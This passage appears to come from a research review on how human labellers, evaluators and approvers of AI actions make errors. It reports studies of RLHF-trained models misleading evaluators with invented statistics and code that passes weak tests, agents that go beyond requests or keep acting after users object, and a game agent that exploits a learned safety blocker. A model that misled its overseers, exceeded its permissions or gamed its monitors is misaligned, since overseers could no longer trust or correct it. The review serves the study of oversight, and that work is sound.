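The ranking assumes that the supervisor is right more often than wrong about the behaviour in question. A supervisor who is reliably wrong, with a negative J, belongs at the top. The third and fourth rows also overlap. OLMo lost about 9 points when answers that lacked a certain notation were rejected, which is more than it lost when either kind of judgement was reversed at random 20% of the time.

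Which errors do the most damage can depend on the model. Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment on a Qwen model that had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python", so the word that had ruined the other models did not harm it. But accepting near misses, which had only stalled the other models, made its performance collapse at every tolerance they tried except the smallest, 0.01%.

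## Experiments on people who label, judge and demonstrate

In most of the training experiments, a program simulated the supervisor and the experimenters chose its error rate. Experiments on people instead measure how often annotators fail. These rates are often high and change with conditions that an analyst might not think to record, such as the order of the items or the history of the model under review.

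### Slips and mistakes in labelling tweets

*Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (Pandey, Purohit and colleagues, 2022) is the closest thing to a human reliability analysis of annotators. It uses James Reason's distinction between slips and mistakes to examine how the order of the items could cause each. An annotator who has seen too few examples of a category makes mistakes because their idea of it is still incomplete. An annotator who knows the category can still slip if it has not come up for a while, because a more recent category comes to mind first. Both errors look the same in the data, but more examples should reduce mistakes, while a better order should reduce slips.

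In a laboratory study, three graduate research assistants each sorted the same 800 tweets about three hurricanes in 2017 into four categories: damage to infrastructure, rescue and donations, affected individuals, and not relevant. They could not go back to earlier tweets. The longer a category had been absent, the fewer assistants recognised it. The evidence is weak, because few tweets followed a long gap and the assistants also made many errors after short gaps. Two of them agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.82), but the third agreed much less with either (0.48 and 0.46), so one person's reading of the categories may account for many of the errors. The "correct" labels came from an earlier crowdsourcing project, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements.

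In a second experiment, paid workers on a crowdsourcing site each labelled about 20 tweets. Three of the tweets concerned affected individuals, the rarest category. In the sequence designed to cause slips, two of these came close together near the start and the third came at the end, after about 15 other tweets. In the sequence designed to show mistakes, the three were evenly spaced. Pandey and colleagues rotated the three tweets through the three positions so that a hard tweet would not always fall in the same place.

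| Sequence | Error at first position | Second | Third | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips (44 people) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Mistakes (38 people) | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

After the long gap, nearly half the workers mislabelled a tweet about affected individuals. That tweet was also the last in the sequence, so haste or boredom may have contributed.

The result for mistakes was inconclusive. If workers were learning the category, their error rate should have fallen from one position to the next, but it was lowest at the start, then rose and fell. Pandey and colleagues say that the sample was too small to settle the matter and that they did not know what the workers already understood.

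The statistical test is also hard to interpret. Pandey and colleagues describe it in one place as comparing the third position with the average of the first two, and in another as comparing it with their union. The average is 0.19 and the third position is 0.18, a difference too small to give a p-value of 0.07 with 38 people. If they instead counted anyone who erred at either of the first two positions, they compared two chances to err with one, so the rate would tend to fall even if nobody had learned anything. The same method would make an increase in slips harder to detect, so that result is somewhat more secure.

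For their later simulations, Pandey and colleagues described forgetting with a curve whose values they estimated from the crowd experiment:

error probability = 0.75 ÷ (1 + e^(0.9025 − 0.0434*t*))

If *t* counts the tweets since the category last appeared, the error probability is 22% after one tweet, 33% after 15 and 59% after 50. It levels off at 75%, the error rate from guessing among four categories. The fit is rough. The curve gives about 34% for the long gap in the slip sequence, but the workers' actual error rate there was 48%.

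Rare categories collect the most slips of this kind because they have the longest gaps, and the wrong label is likely to be whichever category has been common lately. In a live stream about a disaster, warnings dominate the first hours and appeals for donations come later, so annotators would be most likely to mislabel a late warning, which may also differ in content from the early ones. If all annotators see the items in the same order, they will tend to slip on the same items, and a majority vote will keep the error. Giving each annotator a separate random order would make their slips coincide less often, though rare categories would still collect the most errors. Pandey and colleagues proposed a scheduler that holds back categories that appear too often. It improved the trained classifier, but they tested it only on simulated annotators that they had programmed to forget.

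### Two error rates for the same labels

Chew and colleagues propose a measurement-error model with separate terms for the item, the annotator and the round of labelling. The model shows how much an error rate depends on which answer is treated as correct. They estimate the terms by fitting a regression that predicts whether a label is wrong and gives each item, annotator and round its own adjustment. If the adjustments for items vary widely, for example, some items are much harder than others. Whatever the adjustments do not explain is residual noise.

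They applied this to VariErr, a dataset in which four annotators judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether one follows from the other, and explained each answer. Two months later, the same four people reviewed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. An error can therefore mean either an answer that differs from the consensus or one that its own author later rejected.

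| Standard for an error | Typical error probability | Spread between items | Spread between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departs from the consensus | 18% | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Its author later rejects it | 7% | 0.05 | 1.19 |

The spreads are standard deviations in log-odds. Errors depend mostly on the item when they are judged by the consensus. The typical error probability was about 6% for clear items and 35% for ambiguous ones, although this comparison is partly circular because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items from the pattern of the annotations. When annotators judged their own answers later, errors depended almost entirely on the person. An annotator one standard deviation above the typical rate would reject about 21% of their own answers, and one standard deviation below, about 2%. Annotators were also less likely to reject their answers on ambiguous items, where they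 presumably had a reason for the answer that others did not share.

An analyst using the first standard would rewrite ambiguous items, while one using the second would retrain particular annotators. Chew and colleagues think the second standard fits this dataset better, partly because certain pairs of annotators consistently endorsed each other's reasoning. But with only four annotators, the estimate of how much people differ is very uncertain.

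Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, suggest a cheaper test for AI annotators. They give the AI's instructions to two new people and attribute part of the AI's errors to the task itself, in the proportion

human error rate ÷ (human error rate + AI error rate)

The formula probably understates the role of the task. If the people and the AI each mislabel 10% of items, it attributes only half of the AI's errors to the task, even though the AI did no worse than the people.

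### Looking for something rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, as dangerous commands, frauds and cancerous cells are. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blasts" and other cells. When 10% of the images were blasts, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts.

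A majority vote among seven students missed even more. Voting amplifies whichever answer is more common. If each of three people is right with probability *q*, the majority is right with probability

*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*)

which is lower than *q* whenever *q* is below one half.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images. A third of the images were seeded tests, and the app showed the right answer after each one. When blasts also made up 20% of the seeded tests, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the other cells. Combining nine yes-or-no answers per image reduced the misses to 28%, and a neural network trained on the combined labels missed 24%. If the nine people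 had erred independently, a majority vote would have missed between 17% and 27%, so they probably tended to miss the same images.

When Epping and colleagues raised the share of blasts in the seeded tests to 50%, people missed fewer blasts and wrongly flagged more of the other cells, although the unlabelled images were the same. Seeded tests with feedback can therefore change the error rate they are meant to measure. Teams that want an accurate rate should withhold the answers or make targets as rare in the tests as in the real work. The balanced tests might be better if the main aim is to reduce misses.

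Wolfe (2022) found in *How one block of trials influences the next* that feedback can cause the effect. On the same app, 803 people judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, without knowing how common melanomas were. With feedback, they missed more melanomas when 20% of the images showed one than when 50% did. Without feedback, the difference disappeared. The students in the blood-cell experiment also had no feedback in the main part, but the experimenters had told them the proportion of blasts, which may have had the same influence. The shift in Wolfe's participants carried over into the next block of 80 images and was as strong in the second half of that block as in the first. Neither the length of the break nor medical training made a significant difference.

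Because the prevalence effect biases everyone in the same direction, a project can correct for it. In some conditions, Epping and colleagues asked for a probability instead of a yes or no, then used the seeded tests to adjust each person's answers. This adjustment made the answers more cautious, which raised individual misses to nearly 60%. Averages of nine adjusted answers were consistently too low. Of the images with an average between about 29% and 43%, roughly three-quarters were blasts. A second adjustment, applied to the averages, cut misses to about 9% while wrongly flagging about 3% of the other cells.

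### Tiredness and speed

The evidence on fatigue is weaker than is often assumed. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels also grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, which can be a sign of inattention.

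Neither measure shows that the students made more errors. With the final mix of labels, a random order would produce an average run of about 1.6, so the later runs were only slightly longer than expected by chance. Agreement depended much more on timing. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets whose first and last labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the wider gaps in later batches to coursework deadlines. The software hid each student's labels from the others, but students working side by side could have talked, which would have inflated the early agreement.

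Older studies found little decline in accuracy. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) tracked long-term crowd workers and measured an average drop of 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), accuracy tended to rise as people labelled more images. An analyst who raised an annotator's error probability for every extra hour of work could therefore be wrong about both the direction and the size of the change. Practice may raise accuracy while boredom lowers it, and practice will have the stronger effect when the task is short and varied.

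Pushing workers to go fast enough does lower their accuracy, but the resulting errors can be mostly random. *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016) describes a method that shows workers a stream of images too fast for reliable answers. When workers set their own pace, a typical task took 1.7 seconds per image. In the fast version, workers often press the key late and mark the wrong image. Each worker sees the images in a different random order, so the late presses fall on different images, and a statistical model of the delays can then recover the right labels.

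Extra answers do not help in the same way when people do not understand the rules. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants checked labels pre-filled by an AI, some of which the experimenters had made wrong. Participants were right only 31% of the time when spotting the error required a conceptual understanding of the labelling rules. At that accuracy, a majority vote would usually confirm the AI's error.

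### Whether annotators notice a wrong choice

Some projects ask annotators to explain their choices, partly in the hope that they will catch their own mistakes. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested something close to this. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice on a new page. Four times per person, the page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen an accurate account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

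To the annotator, a swap looks the same as clicking the wrong answer by mistake and then being asked for reasons. In the terms of human reliability analysis, the explanation page would recover only about 9% of such slips. Wu's page did not show both answers side by side, and one that did might recover more. Some annotators may have noticed a swap and said nothing, but the wrong label would still stand.

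The experiment suggests that many preferences are weak, but it does not show that 91% of preferences are wrong or arbitrary. Other evidence also suggests that many are weak. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in another dataset received ratings across the whole scale, and proposes asking people the same question twice to find the items on which they have no stable view.

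Wu also trained reward models on preferences with 30% of the labels reversed. Reversing labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing them on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. If annotators err mainly on close pairs, an average error rate understates the damage. But Wu's evidence that weak preferences are easier to overturn comes from AI judges, and the experiment on people did not compare close pairs with clear ones.

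### Evaluators whose error rate rose

In the studies described so far, the items did not change in response to the annotators, but they can when a policy is trained on human approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy this way, using rewards derived from people's judgements. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects the people who judge the policy's work.

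The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, allowing three minutes for each, and 10 programming students to judge the programs, allowing ten minutes for each. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from a model before or after training.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Wrongful acceptance before | After |
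|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model trained on people's judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests, imitating how the students check code | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions cannot explain the increase. The models' actual accuracy barely changed. The evaluators did not become careless either. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds against 540).

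The outputs had changed in ways that defeated the evaluators' usual methods. Before training, the arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were consistent and sometimes cited invented statistics. The students typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed them all. Its code was also harder to read, so the students relied on the tests even more. Wen and colleagues had built this kind of exploitable human error into the code reward by imitating the students' tests.

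Whether ordinary training would do this is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models received none of the passages. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly and the reward model could not check its answers, which left persuasion as the main way to get a higher reward. When they repeated one of the question-answering experiments with a newer model and full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

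Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that cutting long inputs is common, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, since many supervisors approve work whose sources they have not read. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice, and a developer who noticed that most questions were unanswerable would normally fix them.

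Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the study with human evaluators, and their criticism does not overturn its finding that evaluators who had the full passages accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But the criticism removes the reason to expect rises of 18 to 24 percentage points from a well-run project. The new result also suggests that the danger is greatest when the policy cannot do the task or when the reward does not depend on whether the policy has done it.

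In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while misleading language became more common. *RLHS* (2025) tests a possible remedy in a simulated marketplace, where people rate an AI's shopping advice once when they decide whether to buy and again after learning more about how the purchase turned out. Training on the later ratings should give less reward to advice that only sounds good.

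The standard methods would give Wen and colleagues' evaluators the same error probability before and after the model was trained. The people, time limit, screen and instructions were the same, and none of the usual performance shaping factors covers a model that has adapted to its judges. A developer should therefore measure the evaluators' error probability again after each round of training.

### Demonstrators of different skill

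For demonstrators, the standard comparison is robomimic, a set of robot-learning experiments that Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues published in 2021. People remotely controlled a simulated robot arm to do tasks such as fitting a square nut over a peg. One dataset held 200 demonstrations by a single proficient operator. Another held 300 by six operators, whom the researchers classed as better, okay or worse, with two in each group.

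Policies trained on the single operator's data generally did better, despite having a third fewer demonstrations. On the nut task, a simple policy that saw only the current situation succeeded in roughly four out of five attempts after training on the proficient operator's data, but in only about half after training on the mixed group's data. The drop was much smaller for a policy with a memory of its recent steps. One likely reason is that six people act differently in the same situation, and the recent steps help indicate whose approach the robot is following.

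Every demonstration in both datasets succeeded, so an analyst who defined an error as failing the task would give every operator an error probability of zero. Yet the policies trained on these demonstrations differed widely. The differences lay in how the operators completed the task, for example whether they hesitated or took a roundabout path. An analysis of demonstrators would need to count departures from a smooth and consistent method, which standard human reliability analysis usually ignores when the task is completed.

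The comparison does not separate the effect of skill from that of variety, since the mixed group was both less skilled and more diverse than the single operator. Six equally skilled people with different styles might also be hard to imitate. Later work treats consistency as part of quality. In 2025, Joey Hejna and colleagues scored demonstrations partly by how predictable the operator's actions were in each situation, and found that dropping the low-scoring ones improved the trained policies.

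## Experiments and usage data on people who approve or block an AI's actions

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest experiment to date on people who approve an agent's actions, and announced that an automatic classifier would replace manual approval as the default in Claude Code. Smaller studies by independent researchers found lower error rates, but even with the best interface, people approved about a quarter of the actions they should have stopped.

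### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a test environment and approve or refuse its commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, so the wrongful acceptance rate was 86.4%, compared with the 11% estimated using HEART for this task. With so many testers, chance would move the observed rate by only about two percentage points.

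Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, not the same person early and late in a session. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the drop within any one person would be smaller than these figures suggest.

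Anthropic also ran its classifier on the same commands. It reports the totals and the number of disagreements, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so requiring approval from both would have reduced the misses to 110. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, although neither saw the other's answer. In THERP's terms, the dependence is about 60%, which is above the "high" level. This estimate is rough because it rests on six catches, but it doesn't support the idea that people will catch what an AI checker overlooks.

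### Prompts and plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This rate does not prove that they are careless, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9%.

Users refuse about 3% of all commands, and nearly all commands are presumably safe. If the testers in the experiment refused safe commands equally often, then J, the gap between how often they approved good commands and bad ones, was about 0.14 early in a session and 0.02 after 50 prompts. By that point they were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one, so a policy trained on those decisions would learn almost nothing about danger. This calculation applies the users' refusal rate to a different group, the testers, because Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands.

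Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, usually one broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The experiment measures what people do when a prompt appears, so it leaves out commands that run without one.

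People treat plans quite differently from command prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, when the user still has the goal in mind and can easily change course. A command prompt interrupts work already under way, and refusing it delays the result. This suggests that people will exercise judgement if the software prompts them at a sensible moment about something they understand. Experienced users seem to want this. *Hedwig* surveyed 21 of them, and 11 preferred to check in at key milestones.

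However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they caught an error, and plans probably need correction more often than individual commands do. Nobody has reported hiding a dangerous step in a plan to see how many people notice. Approving a sound plan also does not cover what an agent improvises later. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

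*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists six things a designer can vary in an approval request, including what the user approves, how finely the software divides the decisions, which responses it offers and how much information it shows. Plans and command prompts differ in most of these, so Anthropic's usage data cannot show which difference matters.

Lack of information is one likely cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and judged that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

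### Showing the consequence

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better information helps. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. Only someone who connects the file's contents with the original instruction can see the problem.

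Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces. J, in the last column, is calculated from the two approval rates.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 0.37 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 0.47 |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 0.55 |
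| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The consequence statement (in the example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows) reduced unsafe approvals further, but the difference could be due to chance. The adjusted reduction was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement also did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement.

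Reviewers also take longer when they are given better information. At 100 requests a day, a reviewer would spend about 27 minutes with the shortest prompt and about 55 minutes with the consequence statement. The statements in the experiment were always correct, but the monitoring program that would write them in practice detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. A reviewer who relied on the statements might do worse than usual on the violations the program missed.

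### Objections to Anthropic's figure

The testers were not working on their own code, so they would lose nothing if a command destroyed it. They may also have assumed that a test environment was safe to damage. Both would make them approve more than a developer would at work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* provides some evidence that developers catch dangerous actions in real sessions. It describes 52 dangerous actions that the agent attempted during employees' own work, some of which were included because an employee refused them. But the set can't be used to calculate a blocking rate, since nobody knows how many similar actions employees approved without noticing the danger.

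Other features of the experiment would make the testers look better than ordinary users. They knew they were being evaluated, the command was clearly dangerous, and none of them could turn off the prompts, as far as Anthropic's description shows.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to find that manual approval works badly. It chose the commands, did not publish them with the results, and used them to show that its classifier blocked 89%. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of the 52 real actions, and Anthropic conceded then that the change was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The experiment compares the classifier with typical reviewers rather than careful ones.

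Its evidence from real sessions is weaker. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have kept manual approval. Also, a model rather than a person graded the harm.

Simon Willison, an independent developer who commented on Anthropic's announcement, accepted that people stop reading prompts when they have to confirm every few steps, but had reservations about the classifier. It still missed 11% of the commands, and Willison wanted independent confirmation that it could resist malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

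An independent experiment with different users found a lower human error rate. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the request.

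| Study and condition | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding commands | One per session | 86% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 55% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence statement | 50% | 24% | 14% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 40% | 6% |

The much higher error rate in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with the prevalence effect, in which people are more likely to miss rare targets. The sessions in the other two studies were also short, at about 20 and 11 minutes. But the participants and tasks differed too, so the table doesn't show which difference caused the gap. It suggests that an analyst should not use 86% for a reviewer who sees a few well-explained requests, or 40% for a programmer who sees hundreds of commands.

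Some of the errors Yan counts are also debatable. Of the people who approved every action themselves, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many users would welcome it. The approval rate falls to 32% for the other six actions.

### Fewer prompts and standing rules

In Yan's experiment, filtering out some of the harmless prompts did not lead people to block more of the bad actions. A model automatically allowed 8 safe actions and passed the other 10 actions to the user, which raised the share of bad actions among the prompts from 39% to 70%. People in this condition approved 46.1% of the bad actions, compared with 40.3% for people who saw every action. The session may have been too short for the extra prompts to tire people and dull their judgement. Still, a developer who filters out easy cases should not assume that people will judge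 the remaining ones well.

A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act. They then approved 66.8% of the bad actions they were asked about.

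This high rate could partly be a selection effect, since people who felt strongly about an action could rule it out with "never" and would not see a prompt for it. But selection cannot explain the whole difference. Of all bad actions, including those the rules settled automatically, 60% went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. The data do not show why people became more permissive. People in this group felt as much in control as those in the other groups.

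A developer who trains on approvals would therefore be taking a risk by treating them as statements of preference. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes the same point about professionals, whose repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. People who give individual prompts little scrutiny may still be supervising the agent. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve more actions automatically than beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more often.

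A supervisor's intervention can fail because the agent doesn't stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and agents, examined 42 incidents in which the agent had relatively little autonomy and intervention still failed. In 25 of them, the agent carried on or went further after the user objected. An analyst who counted only human errors would miss these cases, because the supervisor did what the job required.

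### Checking work after the agent has finished

Reviewing finished work gives a supervisor more time and something concrete to test, but people still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each used a coding agent for six tasks. Two tasks had correct code, two had code with an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail, and two had code with a silent fault that the tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

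Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults with a result. The success rate ranged from 17% for beginners to 57% for advanced programmers, and from 8% to 75% across tasks. Familiarity with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Confidence was a poor guide to performance. In 79% of the tasks where participants missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so judging reviewers by keyboard activity could reward the wrong ones. The longer times do not prove that slowing everyone down would help, since fixing a fault itself takes time.

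An obvious failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 result comes from only six people, and over the whole experiment participants did no better after an obvious failure than before one.

Better displays can increase confidence without improving accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants used the standard display, which lists every step. When the task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family, the person and the agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed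 it, although the basket showed only two.

The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been without the display. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This is a mistake rather than a slip, so asking them to review the same process again would probably not help.

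### Vigilance and complacency

Psychologists have studied long periods of monitoring since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. His participants watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and responded when it occasionally made a double jump. Within half an hour they were missing more of the double jumps, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

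People also stop checking a machine because it has been reliable, even if they are not tired. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had participants operate a flight simulator by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. Participants missed more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They caught failures much more easily when watching the engines was their only task. This tendency to stop checking is called automation complacency, and it depends on having something else to do. A programmer who approves an AI's commands while trying to finish a feature is in a similar position.

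Fatigue and learned expectation could both explain why blocking fell from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study, because answering 50 harmless prompts is tiring and also leads the user to expect more of them. The remedies differ, since a break should help a tired supervisor, but one who has learned to expect safe commands will still expect them afterwards.

Dissanayake and colleagues' results fit an explanation based on learned expectations better than one based on fatigue. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Fatigue alone would have lowered that share. Practice may account for some of the improvement, and participants did only six tasks, far fewer than a day of approvals would involve.

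Nobody seems to have measured a full fatigue curve for people who approve agents' actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates one in which sending a reviewer more requests helps up to a point and then does harm, and it calls for a study of real reviewers. Until that study is done, analysts have little more than Anthropic's two data points.

The problem may get worse as agents improve. Mitchell and colleagues apply an argument that Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. When a machine takes over the routine work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, yet still has to step in when something unusual happens, and these cases are the hardest. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss too many. These seeded tests might also counter complacency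 by making errors less rare. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the risk that employers would use such monitoring to judge staff.

### Taking over a vehicle

A driver who supervises an automated car has the same problem with much less time. In the usual experiment, someone sits in a simulator or on a test track while the car drives itself without incident, and then the car meets a situation it cannot handle. In a 2013 simulator study, Christian Gold and colleagues varied how much warning drivers received. Drivers with less warning reacted sooner but took over less well, so an analyst should count a late takeover and a poor takeover as separate errors.

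Some of these failures happen even when the driver is watching. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track until the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal an obstacle. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some still drove into the obstacle while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

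In IDHEAS-ECA's terms, these drivers detected the obstacle but failed to understand that they had to act. Someone who reads a dangerous command in full and assumes the agent has a good reason for it makes a similar error. Cameras that check where a supervisor is looking would not detect this kind of failure, although they could detect the inattention that preceded the fatal Uber test-car crash in 2018.

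Approving commands is easier than taking over control in one respect, because most approval prompts wait for an answer. Takeover experiments are more relevant to agents that proceed unless someone objects.

### A person who blocks, and a program that learns to

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues ran an early experiment that traced supervisors' errors into a trained system. They wanted an AI to learn video games by trial and error without ever making certain moves, which they called catastrophes. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When the AI was about to make a forbidden move, the person replaced it with a safe one and the AI received a penalty. The researchers then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over the job.

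In two simple games, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe. In the harder third game, Road Runner, the AI was not supposed to lose a life on the first level, but it could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the level. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the AI learned to wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it, and the Blocker did not recognise the danger. The death rate then rose almost to the rate without supervision.

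The researchers looked for wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. They spent 20 minutes correcting these labels, then retrained the Blocker.

| Road Runner | Deaths per frame | Equivalent to one death every |
|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| Blocker trained on the original labels | 0.002 | 500 frames |
| Blocker trained on the corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

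A few hours of supervision had therefore produced labels with enough errors to matter, even though the supervisors were two of the paper's authors and had defined the catastrophes themselves. The twentyfold improvement shows how valuable it can be to check labels when a policy is searching for weaknesses. The paper does not report how many labels were wrong, so it gives no human error probability. It also does not compare the result with a Blocker retrained on the original labels, so some of the improvement could be luck in training. One way the researchers looked for errors was to review frames where the Blocker disagreed with the person, which other projects could also do.

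### Why rare dangers are expensive

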